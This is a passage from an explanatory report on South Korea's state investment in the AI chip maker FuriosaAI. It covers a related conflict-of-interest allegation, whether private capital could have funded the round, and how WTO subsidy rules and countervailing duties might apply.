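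The criticism continued in November, when opposition lawmaker Cho Bae-sook said that Ha Jung-woo, vice-chairman of the presidential AI committee, had been a technical adviser to Upstage and held 10,000 of its shares. The science ministry replied that it had selected Upstage after an expert evaluation, and the government denied that Ha had any influence (이, 2026, *野, 하정우-업스테이지 특혜 의혹 제기…정부 "영향력 없었다"*). Although the allegation does not concern FuriosaAI, it shows why a programme that buys shares in named companies needs strict conflict-of-interest rules, since even a sound choice looks suspicious if an official has a connection to the company.

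The government's main defence is that private markets fail when a chip company is starting mass production and has high costs but still little revenue. FSC chairman Lee Eog-weon also called for patient capital when he visited FuriosaAI in May, according to Asia Business Daily.

This argument has some merit. The average Korean deal in The VC's figures was about 12 billion won, and FuriosaAI's round was about 70 times as large. Most venture capital funds can't put even a tenth of the round's total into one company. Investors who have to return money to clients within a few years may also avoid a chip company that won't list before late 2028.

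But the April figures weaken the argument in FuriosaAI's case. Private investors seemed willing to provide 400 billion won, close to the bottom of the range the company had hoped for in January. Mirae Asset alone invested 300 billion won in Rebellions, though alongside the state, so at least one Korean financial group can make very large investments. Private investors could apparently have financed a smaller FuriosaAI, but perhaps not one that doubles its production while also developing a 2-nanometre chip.

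Whether that justifies the state's 420 billion won depends on how much speed matters. With only private money, FuriosaAI might have made 20,000 cards in 2027 instead of 40,000, or delayed its next chip until RNGD earned enough to pay for it. The government could argue that FuriosaAI would not survive competition from Nvidia after such a delay. It could also have tested that claim by paying half in 2026 and the rest once FuriosaAI had sold an agreed number of cards. That would have reduced the public's possible loss, although suppliers might have hesitated to reserve memory and factory capacity for a company whose funding was uncertain.

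### Could other countries treat the investment as a subsidy?

Global Trade Alert, an independent project that monitors trade policy, lists the Export-Import Bank of Korea's 20 billion won investment as "certainly harmful" in *Eximbank provides KRW 20 billion for AI semiconductor firm FuriosaAI* (2026). The label means the investment almost certainly favours a domestic company over foreign competitors. It does not measure how much those competitors lose, and it is not a legal ruling.

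Global Trade Alert classifies the purchase as a single-company subsidy that affects foreign companies selling in South Korea, not as an export subsidy, even though an export bank made the investment. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules prohibit subsidies that depend on a company exporting, while other subsidies can be challenged only if they harm another member's interests. The same reasoning would apply to the National Growth Fund's purchase, which is more than 18 times as large.

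Under WTO rules, a government's purchase of shares is a subsidy only if it benefits the company, which it does if private investors would not normally have invested on the same terms. FuriosaAI has a good defence because, according to its notices, it offered all Class 6 shares at the same price, and private investors in the round, including foreign ones, put in 400 billion won. A complaining government could answer that these investors paid that price only because they expected the state to support the company. Evidence that the fund attracted investors who would otherwise have stayed away would show that it served its purpose, but would also make it harder for South Korea to argue that the price was a normal commercial one.

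Governments can also act without going to the WTO first, by imposing extra duties on subsidised imports that injure their own industry. In 2003, for example, the United States imposed duties of about 44% on memory chips from Hynix, now SK Hynix, after deciding that a rescue by Korean banks was a subsidy directed by the government.

The listing shows no government objection to the FuriosaAI investment, and a formal case seems unlikely for now. Another country would have to show that FuriosaAI was harming its companies, which is hard when Nvidia's revenue is tens of thousands of times larger. The risk of a case will grow if FuriosaAI succeeds abroad. The Stockholm data centre alone could take 8,800 cards, and a foreign competitor that lost an order of that size would have reason to ask its government to examine who paid for FuriosaAI's expansion.
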